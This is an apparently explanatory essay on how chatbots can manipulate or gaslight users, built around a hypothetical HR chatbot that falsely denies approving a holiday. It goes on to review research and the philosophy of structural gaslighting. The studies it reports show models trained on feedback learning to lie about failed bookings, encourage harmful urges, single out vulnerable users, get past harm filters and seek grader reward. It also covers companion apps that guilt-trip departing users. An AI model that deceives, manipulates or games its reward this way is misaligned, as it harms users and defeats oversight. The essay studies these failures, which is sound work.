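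A chatbot gains from targeting vulnerable users only if it can identify them. Among 10,000 users, it gains 0.4 for each of the 200 vulnerable ones it manipulates, or 80 in total. It loses 0.5 for every other user it manipulates by mistake, so 160 mistakes would cancel the gain. If it wrongly targets more than about 1.6 per cent of the other users, it would do better to be honest with everyone. Long conversations and stored notes about users make such mistakes less likely.

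The company could deduct points whenever a reviewer catches manipulation. But if reviewers read only one conversation in ten, the deduction has to exceed 4 points to outweigh a gain of 0.4 points, and it works only if reviewers recognise the manipulation.

### The experiment with simulated users

The numbers don't show that training would produce such a policy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta. Because of its safety training, it initially behaved properly in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

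The chatbot had four tasks. In therapy conversations, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and highly rated replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage drug abuse, theft and violence. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In another task, simulated users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

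In the last task, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure, and they gave bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged them from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Nobody gave the chatbot examples to copy, so training could only build on random variation in its own replies. Because the researchers knew the starting model and the reward, this is about as clear as evidence can be that the reward was a source of the behaviour. The chatbot hid the risks of smoking because users who didn't hear about them were more likely to smoke and then gave better ratings, which meets Pepp and colleagues' condition.

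The booking task comes closest to gaslighting. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket may well wonder whether she misread the confirmation. But she would already have rated the conversation, so her later confusion could not affect the chatbot's reward. Training rewarded the lie because it made her believe something false, and any self-doubt was a side effect. None of the four tasks rewarded the chatbot for making people distrust their memory or judgment, so the experiment is good evidence about manipulation but only indirect evidence about gaslighting.

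To study targeting, Williams and colleagues returned to the therapy task but made only some users vulnerable. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and rated harmful replies badly. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges and give everyone else suitable advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't suggest gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

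This behaviour is hard to detect from outside. The trained chatbots often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2 per cent of the users had been vulnerable, the scores didn't change. A tester who asks the HR chatbot a hundred sensible questions could also miss the problem, because none of the questions would come from someone who sounded easy to manipulate.

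### What the attempted fixes did

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

They also had another language model filter out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter missed. In the therapy task, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline replies that got through.

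When the researchers let the chatbot reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It did this even though they had never trained it on its reasoning. They call such justification "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. An investigator who found kind intentions in the HR chatbot's reasoning should therefore still check what its training rewarded.

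The experiment's biggest weakness is that no real users took part. Real people might not reward bad advice so reliably, although the targeting result means that only a few of them would have to. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large. They also cite a study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators into accepting wrong answers.

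### Behaviour that spreads without earning anything

A behaviour can become more common during training even if it earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple artificial model that was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. The researchers arranged for an unrelated trait to occur more often in good actions, and training made the trait more common. When they arranged for it to occur more often in bad actions, training made it rarer.

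The same could happen to a chatbot's tone. Suppose raters prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers in the training data happen to sound more certain. The chatbot will come to sound more certain although nobody rewarded certainty. If users then start to doubt themselves, the tone has influenced them, but training didn't produce the tone because of that influence. Carroll and colleagues discuss the rival explanation, that the chatbot sounds certain because this tone fooled the raters.

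Comparing checkpoints can't distinguish between these explanations, because the certain tone becomes more common either way. A better test is to write pairs of answers with the same content, one certain and one hesitant, and give them to the same raters. If the certain versions score higher even when the answers are wrong, raters probably rewarded the tone because it misled them. If the scores don't differ, the tone probably spread because it accompanied something else they rewarded. Developers often train a separate model to predict what raters will like, and they can easily run thousands of such pairs through it.

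### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

All of this is harder to apply to a product that researchers can study only from outside. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, reply when a user tries to leave. They had a language model write the user's side of a short conversation. After the chatbot's fourth reply, they sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the chatbot's response. They collected 200 of these responses from each of six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz.

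Two people then sorted the replies and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies made users feel that they were leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

Such replies could come from at least three of the four sources. The chatbots may be imitating people, who also say "leaving already?" to each other. An app's maker may have written a needy character. Or training may have rewarded long conversations, and making users feel guilty as they try to leave prolongs them. Error is the least likely source, since a chatbot has all the information it needs to understand "I think I'll log off now".

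There is some reason to suspect that chatbots guilt-trip departing users because training rewarded them for keeping people talking. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One of these companies, Chai Research, has published a paper on training chatbots for engagement. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show why any particular app produced any particular goodbye. To find out, the company behind the app would have to compare its chatbot's farewells before and after such training, or train a version with no reward for what happens after the user says goodbye. If the guilt trips disappeared without that reward, it would show that the chatbot had learned them because they prolonged conversations.

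### Learning to please the grader

Many newer systems learn mostly from a grader, an automatic process that scores their outputs, and not from users. A model can score well without having any notion of a grader. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical model of training, points out that in the extreme case a system could just memorise a good action for every situation. But a model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that.

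Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-only training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents set the grader's preferences against the leadership's because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that everyone else likes it too.

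Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. With a late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. With an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Training had apparently made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

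Whether a reply occurs because of its influence on the user depends partly on how replies are graded in training. If users do the grading, the chatbot has to influence them to get a good grade. If a program awards points whenever a dispute closes, the HR chatbot may blame the employee's memory because that gets her to give up, so its influence on her still helps explain the reply. But if another model grades the transcript and scores firm answers higher, the chatbot may be firm only because firmness raises its score. The employee's self-doubt is then a by-product, although it harms her just as much.

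Testers could adapt the method to find out which is true. They would teach one copy of the HR chatbot that its grader rewards dropped claims, and another that its grader rewards correct decisions. If only the first copy blames employees' memories, the chatbot is probably doing so for the reward.

It isn't clear how far the finding extends. Højmark and colleagues studied coding tasks and warn that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. This suggests that training on a grader's scores won't always produce a model that seeks to please the grader, though it doesn't undermine the measurements on o3.

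Researchers are now trying to predict when it will. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The simplified model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes a system more likely to seek reward, because working out what a grader will reward may help with almost any task, while a trick for passing one coding test is useless elsewhere. If this is right, a chatbot that an employer builds on a general-purpose model could inherit this tendency even if the employer never rewarded the chatbot for anything.

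### Who can run the checks

A user can usually test only for error, by supplying the missing information and asking again. A deployer can also remove its own instructions and rerun the conversation. Normally only the developer can compare checkpoints or change the reward, except with open models like Olmo 3, whose checkpoints anyone can download.

An employee who complains about the HR chatbot will therefore probably never find out whether it learned its reply from human text or from a reward. She can still ask her employer what the chatbot's instructions were, whether it could read the log, and how it responds when given the log. If it still blames her memory with the log available and the instructions removed, the cause is probably in the model, and her employer should ask the developer the remaining questions.

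## Measuring the effect on the user's beliefs and self-trust

The HR chatbot's false denial that it had approved her holiday could affect the employee in four ways, and any of them could happen without the others:

1. *A changed belief.* She now thinks the chatbot never approved the holiday.
2. *A distorted memory.* When she thinks back to the exchange, she "remembers" a message telling her to ask her manager.
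3. *Less confidence in one answer.* She still thinks she is right about the holiday, but she wouldn't bet on it.
4. *A lasting loss of self-trust.* Weeks later, she photographs every message she receives and gives way whenever a colleague remembers a meeting differently.

The harm central to gaslighting is a lasting loss of self-trust. Any successful lie changes a belief, but most liars leave their victims' self-trust intact. The distinction matters because researchers mostly measure beliefs, which people can report on a slider in a few seconds.

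### When it is reasonable to give way

A person who meets disagreement often should become less sure. How much less depends on how reliable each side is.

Suppose the employee is right about yes-or-no questions of this kind 95 times in 100. The chatbot is right 90 times in 100, and its mistakes have nothing to do with hers. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that she is right and the chatbot is wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The probability that she is wrong and the chatbot is right is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. So the probability that she is right, given that they disagree, is

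0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68

She should be less sure than she was, but she should still think she is probably right. Now suppose she wrongly believes that the chatbot is right 99 times in 100. The same calculation puts the probability that she is right at 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16, so she will conclude that she is probably mistaken. Her memory is as good as before and her reasoning is sound. Her only error is trusting the chatbot too much, which can make her doubt herself even if no one means her harm.

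On these assumptions, she should defer to the chatbot only if it is more reliable than she is on the question at hand. A chatbot that can read the log may be right 99 times in 100, which would make deferring sensible, but she shouldn't defer to one that is guessing without the log, even if it answers other questions well.

Repeated denials can lower her confidence more than they should. If the chatbot denies the approval three times and she treats each denial as independent evidence from a source that is right 90 times in 100, she will put her chance of being right below 3 per cent. But a chatbot that reads its own earlier replies tends to stick to them, so the second and third denials add very little evidence.

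A disagreement is also evidence about her memory in general, which is how one dispute could damage her self-trust. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her memory is good (right 95 times in 100) and a 10 per cent chance that it is poor (right only 60 times in 100). If the chatbot is right 90 times in 100, she would disagree with it on 14 per cent of questions with a good memory and on 42 per cent with a poor one. Each disagreement therefore triples the odds that her memory is poor. The table shows how likely she should think it is that her memory is poor after disagreements on two separate questions.

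| How often she thinks the chatbot is right | Before any disagreement | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 times in 100 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 99 times in 100 | 10% | 43% | 84% |

These numbers are invented, and few people reason so exactly. If the chatbot agreed with her between denials, that would also restore some of her confidence. The calculation also ignores the possibility that she would lower her opinion of the chatbot instead, as Gurko did. But it shows that a user who overrates the chatbot loses confidence in her memory faster, and that false denials can give even a user who rates it correctly some reason to worry about her memory.

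### Why users may overrate a chatbot

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) offers a possible explanation for misplaced trust. It starts from a theory by Dan Sperber and colleagues that people constantly check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or a speaker who has something to gain. In a person, fluent speech about a difficult subject usually takes knowledge, and patient help takes effort. A chatbot produces both easily, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals", because the fluency is real but doesn't indicate what it would in a person. A chatbot also has no commission to earn, so users lack one of their usual reasons for suspicion.

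This is a hypothesis, and Maynard presents no new data for it. It fits some chatbots better than others. An employee can easily see what her employer gains from denying her a holiday, whereas ChatGPT had no obvious stake in who was mayor of New York. Maynard also accepts that people learned to distrust advertising and may learn to distrust chatbots too.

The interviews in *The Siren Song of LLMs* give some idea of how trust and self-doubt combine. The researchers showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 a manipulative and a neutral reply in each of eleven scripted scenarios. The participants spotted the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons. Self-doubt was one reason a few of them missed it. One participant said a chatbot's intrusive personal question had crossed a line but still didn't call it manipulative.

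Self-doubt made people in these interviews easier to manipulate, but the interviews don't show that a chatbot caused the self-doubt. Participants were reading about someone else's conversation, and none of the eleven scenarios involved a chatbot disputing a user's memory. In one case, doubt was the right reaction. A participant found a reply praising a user for stopping their medication warm-hearted, then read the neutral version and thought, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?"

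### Changing what people believe

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. They then learned more about it in one of three ways and rated it again:

- *Steered:* they talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
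- *Unsteered:* they talked to the model, which had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- *Control:* they read a set of cards, which also favoured one side.

The table shows how many people switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, out of those who began on the other side.

| Topic | Control | Unsteered | Steered |
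|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, another language model found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of the steered model's replies and 8.8 per cent of the unsteered model's. The two versions still changed people's minds about equally often, and the small difference in the table is not statistically significant. In the health conversations, however, the steered version changed more minds.

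More tactics didn't change more minds about policy, perhaps partly because some tactics backfire. People who met appeals to fear or guilt, which were among the most common tactics, were less likely to move towards the model's side. Vilifying another group and casting doubt on outside sources, such as the news, were associated with more change. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting it. Another reason is that the unsteered model could still present a one-sided case, and Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of mind, including those that good arguments produced.

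The tactics are also hard to count. On a set of difficult examples, the model used to count them matched human judgments only 57 per cent of the time.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, reached a similar result with a different model. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or helpful. The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved.

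Someone judging a complaint should therefore be careful about inferring the effect on the user from the transcript. A chatbot that repeatedly guilt-trips a user may not change her mind, and one that uses no tactic a checker would flag may still do so.

Neither experiment measured whether people came to trust their own judgment less, which is the harm of gaslighting. Akbulut and colleagues counted attempts to make people doubt their own perception, a category they define to include gaslighting, but afterwards they asked about people's skill with AI, their attitudes to it and their opinion of the chatbot. Shen and colleagues came closer by asking people before and after the conversation how confident they were, but only about a single belief, such as that overworking can improve life outcomes.

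Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, later tested whether warnings during the conversation help. They gave 488 people an adviser with a harmful hidden goal, and showed some of them labels that named the tactics in its messages and explained what it might be after. People who saw the labels shifted their beliefs 78 per cent less towards the adviser's goal and judged the adviser less reliable. In terms of the earlier calculation, the labels seem to have corrected an overestimate of the adviser's reliability.

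The labels may also have supported people's trust in themselves. While designing them, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. One had already had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The label confirmed this perception, much as friends and teachers confirm people's perceptions in Jones's account of self-trust. The experiment didn't measure whether people relied more on their own judgment afterwards, so the effect on self-trust remains a guess.

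### Agreement that makes people too sure

A chatbot can also damage someone's judgment by agreeing with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

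The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a chatbot for eight rounds. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted this version more and were more willing to use it again.

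These people came away more confident in their own judgment, which is the opposite of the harm gaslighting does. But agreement may make a later contradiction more damaging. If months of pleasant agreement raise a user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 99%, a single false denial could convince her that her memory is wrong. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this. They collected ratings right after one conversation and asked what people intended to do about the conflict, not what they later did.

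How far could agreement take someone? Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round of conversation goes as follows:

1. The user states a view, choosing between the two claims in proportion to how strongly she believes each.
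2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With a probability that the researchers set, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks one piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

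Each report that points to the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, so if she receives twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones, she goes from undecided to over 99 per cent sure that the claim is true. Sycophancy makes such an imbalance likely, because once she leans towards the false claim she states it more often, and the chatbot then supports it more often.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The user became 99 per cent sure of the false claim in almost none of the conversations when the chatbot was never sycophantic, and in half of them when it always was. Even a 10 per cent chance of sycophancy in each reply raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made false claims at random did less damage than one that made them to agree with the user.

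Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. The labels in the experiment by Smith and colleagues may have worked better because they pointed to particular sentences, but a simulated user is hard to compare with real ones.

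The model shows that a person needn't be foolish or ill to spiral into a false belief. Like the employee who overrates the HR chatbot, the simulated user misjudges her source. But no people took part, so the simulation can't show how often this happens. It also can't represent gaslighting, because it doesn't model how much the user trusts her own memory or reasoning.

### What happens in real conversations

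Experiments and simulations don't show how common these problems are in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. That is rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases.

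"Potential" here describes the conversation, so a reply that confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them counts as severe whether or not the user accepts it. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers also found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people often act on a belief without returning to mention it.

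Claude most often distorted users' view of reality by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by inventing something. In most of the affected conversations, users actively sought confirmation and then built on it. Few of these cases resemble Gregory's treatment of Paula in *Gaslight*, since he contradicted her.

Users had rated the conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got higher ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, which many of them came to regret. The difference makes sense, because a person who has accepted a false belief doesn't know anything has gone wrong. High ratings are therefore poor evidence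 that a chatbot has done no harm. They also don't show that users liked the distortion itself, since each rating applied to a whole conversation and only some users left one.

Some users put Claude's judgment above their own, writing things like "you know better than me". But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had weakened these users' self-trust or whether it was already low. Other users regretted sending a message Claude had written for them, with comments like "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users had overruled their own judgment once, but they may well trust it more next time.

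### False memories and abandoned answers

Gregory attacks Paula's memory as well as her beliefs, and chatbots can affect memory too. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions about it from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot built on a language model, while the rest served as a control group. Several of the questions were deliberately misleading. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. The false memories it produced had not faded a week later.

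The chatbot's feedback may partly explain the difference. It told people either that their answers were correct or "Your response does not coincide with the records we have", a message the HR chatbot could also send. But the researchers planned the misleading questions in the experiment, so the results show that a chatbot can distort a witness's memory but don't measure how often chatbots do so by accident.

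A false memory is also different from self-doubt. Someone who clearly "remembers" a detail that was never in the video has no reason to distrust her memory, and participants were still fairly confident in their false memories after a week. If she watches the video again, she may trust her memory less, but with good reason.

People can also give up a correct answer while their memory stays intact. The classic evidence comes from experiments on human groups that Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Participants had to say which of three lines matched another in length. Alone, they were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. When a group of actors unanimously gave a wrong answer, participants went along with it in about 37 per cent of their choices. Some told Asch they had decided they must be wrong and the group right. Others said they hadn't wanted to spoil his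 results.

An employee who drops her claim to a holiday may now doubt her memory, or she may be certain that she is right but want to avoid an argument with her employer. Counting dropped claims wouldn't distinguish between these reasons.

Similar results exist for computer advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, asked 26 British family doctors to prescribe for 20 imaginary patients, then showed them advice from a simulated computer system and let them change their prescriptions. The doctors switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one in 5.2 per cent of cases, but the advice improved their decision in 13.1 per cent, so they would have made more mistakes overall if they had ignored all of it. Whether they switched depended partly on how much they trusted this system and how confident they were in their own decision, the two quantities in the calculation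 about the employee.

The doctors used a simple advice system, not a chatbot that argued with them. The experiment also recorded only their prescriptions, so it doesn't show whether doctors who gave up a correct answer trusted their own judgment any less afterwards.

### Tracking self-trust over time

None of these studies follows people's trust in their own memory or judgment over weeks or months, partly for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify doing real harm to the people they study, and a lasting loss of self-trust is a real harm. Smith and colleagues chose to measure short-term changes in belief to avoid long-term harm to participants.

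But researchers can't measure a loss of self-trust by measuring a change in belief. A voter who changes her mind after a good argument may be proud that she did. If the employee finds a screenshot of the approval, she will again believe she was right about the holiday, but she may still trust herself less because she remembers how easily she gave in.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) shows that longer studies of chatbot users are possible. It followed 981 people for four weeks, but measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot rather than self-trust. A study of self-trust could use trivial material, such as a list of errands, to keep the risk low. The chatbot would dispute some correctly remembered answers in one group and only wrong answers in the other. Everyone would then answer new questions without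 the chatbot, immediately and again some weeks later, after which the researchers would explain what they had done.

The second group matters because people who find out that they were wrong *should* trust their memory a little less. Researchers would compare confidence with accuracy to distinguish justified from unjustified doubt. Someone who still gets 85 per cent of the new questions right but now expects to get only 60 per cent has lost self-trust without good reason.

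On El Kassar's account, self-trust includes feelings and actions as well as beliefs, so a study could record those too. Participants could say how comfortable they felt relying on their memory, and they could choose between betting on their own answer and paying a small fee to look it up. Some questions should be on unrelated subjects, to show how far any loss of self-trust extends.

In an individual complaint, nobody will have measured the user's self-trust beforehand, so an investigator has to reconstruct it. The best evidence is probably a change in her behavior, such as checking things she used to rely on remembering. The investigator should find out whether she does this at home or only when she deals with the chatbot. Colleagues and family may have noticed a change before she did. The investigator should also ask about other possible causes, such as illness, lack of sleep or a manager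 who kept doubting her.

The employee's reaction to learning that the chatbot was wrong also helps show the effect. If she reads the log and is annoyed but otherwise back to normal, she had lost confidence in one answer. If she is still photographing her messages three months later, the damage extends beyond that answer, although some of her caution may be sensible. Anyone who uses a chatbot that denies its own approvals has a good reason to keep copies, even if she trusts her memory completely.

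## Checking for gaslighting by institutions and social structures

Suppose the HR employee works nights, as do most colleagues with similar complaints. The company takes its log offline for maintenance every night, so approvals the chatbot gives at 2 a.m. never reach the log. Managers follow a rule that the log is final. After rejecting enough complaints, they start to see night staff as careless, and older workers warn new ones not to rely on their memory of what the chatbot told them. Nobody planned this, since the engineers wanted a stable system and the managers wanted a rule that treats everyone alike.

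An investigator who reviewed each complaint separately would find an honest manager and a missing record every time, and would see the pattern only by comparing the complaints. Some philosophers would call this structural gaslighting, in which institutions, shared concepts or social arrangements undermine people's self-trust without anyone having to intend it.

### Gaslighting without a gaslighter

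Pohlhaus (2020), in *Gaslighting and Echoing*, describes a structural form of gaslighting, in which a person, practice, image or institution puts unwarranted pressure on someone to doubt their own perception. The company's rule could therefore gaslight the night staff, much as Allen Wood thinks institutions can manipulate people. But if the log were complete, the pressure would be warranted, because it would be fair to ask a worker whose memory conflicts with the log to think again.

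Pohlhaus also discusses how people resist, which may involve withdrawing from those who disbelieve them or confronting an institution together. Outsiders tend to dismiss both as groupthink. Night staff who compare screenshots in a private chat may seem to be making each other more upset, but they are also giving each other the kind of confirmation that, according to Jones, everyone needs for self-trust.

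*White Feminist Gaslighting*, by Berenstain, defines structural gaslighting differently, as conceptual work that functions to hide the connection between a structure of oppression and the harm it regularly produces. Because the definition depends on this function, people who mean well can still engage in structural gaslighting.

*Structural Gaslighting*, by Berenstain, takes several examples from the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, including BiDil, a drug for heart failure. In 2005, the US drug regulator approved it specifically for African American patients. BiDil combined two generic drugs that doctors already used for heart failure. All 1,050 patients in its main trial identified as African American. They did very well on it, but the trial couldn't show that the drug worked better for them than for other people, because it included nobody else. NitroMed, the manufacturer, suggested that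 Black patients' higher death rates might be partly due to differences in the disease itself. Berenstain argues that this explanation drew attention away from the effects of racism on health. The race-specific approval also gave NitroMed 13 more years of patent protection, so the company had a financial reason to favour this explanation, whether or not it made anyone doubt themselves.

The BiDil case shows how much wider this definition is than Pohlhaus's. A patient who blames her illness partly on years of bad housing might lose confidence in that judgment after hearing that the cause is biological. But under this definition, a false explanation that hides the real one is gaslighting even if no one loses confidence in their judgment. Hiding the real explanation is a serious wrong, but not obviously the same wrong that Gregory does to Paula.

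*Structural Gaslighting* insists that gaslighting by structures is the same as gaslighting by individuals, with the same goals, mechanisms and conditions of success. If "goals" means what somebody is aiming at, this brings back the intention that the earlier paper left out. It makes more sense to read "goals" as "functions", although the function of a drug approval is as hard to identify as that of a chatbot's reply.

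The case for a structural concept doesn't depend on these details. In *Cultural Gaslighting*, Ruíz objects to treating gaslighting as something that happens by chance between individuals. Ruíz argues that the mental abuse of Indigenous women and women of colour in North America follows a pattern that serves societies built on settling other people's land. If we look only for individual culprits, we may never ask why the same groups keep becoming victims. Manne (2023) also argues that purely structural cases are possible. She thinks they are easier to understand once we recognise that gaslighting can turn people's morality against them, as well as their rationality.

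### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Social structures can affect self-trust through the concepts that people share. *Gaslighting, first- and second-order* distinguishes disputes over whether a shared concept applies from disputes over which concept to use. Podosky (2021), in *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance*, illustrates both with a conversation at work in which a woman tells a colleague that John brushed up against her bottom and that this was sexual harassment.

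In first-order gaslighting, the colleague replies that he's sure John did it by accident. He and the woman agree that doing it deliberately would be harassment, but she starts to doubt her reading of what happened. In second-order gaslighting, he replies that something so trivial isn't sexual harassment. He accepts her account of what John did but uses a narrower concept of harassment, and she starts to doubt her own understanding of the concept.

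Second-order gaslighting is often unintended because the colleague may be using the words as most people around him do. Factors outside his control largely determine whether his reply shakes her confidence. If company policy and office gossip both use the narrow concept, her usage will look like a mistake. Podosky argues that institutions and everyday conversation keep reproducing established usage, so disputes about words tend to favour people whose usage is already dominant.

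A chatbot could do the same. Suppose the employee finds a screenshot in which the HR chatbot wrote "That should be fine, enjoy your break!" The chatbot acknowledges writing this but replies that only an entry in the holiday calendar counts as approval. The company is entitled to define its terms, but if it never told staff about this definition, the employee has no reason to doubt her ability to understand what she reads. Because language models learn from what people commonly write, they may also favour majority usage in disputes where nobody has told them which concept to use.

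For unintended gaslighting, Podosky also requires that the hearer be disposed to doubt herself because she is subject to systematic epistemic injustice. A man who reports the same incident and receives the same reply hasn't suffered gaslighting, even if he comes to doubt himself, because people don't systematically disbelieve men.

Berenstain's work suggests a reason to question this. Fricker gives the fictional example of Joe, a straight white man whom the police won't believe when he reports that another man is stalking him, and treats their disbelief as a one-off. Berenstain replies that it results from a widespread myth that men can't be victims of stalking or sexual violence. If so, the man in Podosky's office example may also face systematic disbelief, at least on this subject.

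Podosky's requirement seems more useful for predicting who is most at risk than for deciding what counts as gaslighting. Even someone who has always been believed can lose confidence in her memory if a chatbot she greatly overrates contradicts her.

### Bagnoli's objection

In *Normative Isolation*, Bagnoli (2023) denies that gaslighting is a structural wrong and argues that it is a form of domination that succeeds only when the victim accepts it. In *Gaslight*, Gregory gives Paula apparent reasons to conclude that she needs his supervision, such as a brooch that has vanished from her handbag. When she accepts them, she loses confidence in her memory. She also stops seeing herself as someone whose claims others have to take seriously, which Bagnoli calls a loss of self-respect.

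A social structure by itself can't gaslight people, because it can't offer them reasons, blame them or shame them. People do these things to one another, usually over a long time and in relationships that matter to the victim.

Bagnoli tests this on a case where social structures clearly matter. In Stephen Frears's 2013 film *Philomena*, a Catholic girl becomes pregnant and ends up in a convent, where the nuns treat her as a sinner with defective judgment. She comes to believe that she is unfit to be a mother and gives up her son for adoption, which she later regrets. The ideas of sin and penance come from her whole community, and she shares them. But they harm her through the nuns, who blame and shame her in person, and through the other women in the convent, who have stopped resisting and so make submission look normal. Bagnoli concludes that personal relationships explain how structures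 support or damage people's agency, "and not vice versa".

Bagnoli also objects to calling it gaslighting whenever a listener doubts what someone says, because this blurs the line between gaslighting and prejudice. Bystanders' prejudices can help gaslighters, some of whom would fail without them. But what they do is gaslighting only because they aim to dominate the victim, though they may not be fully aware of this aim.

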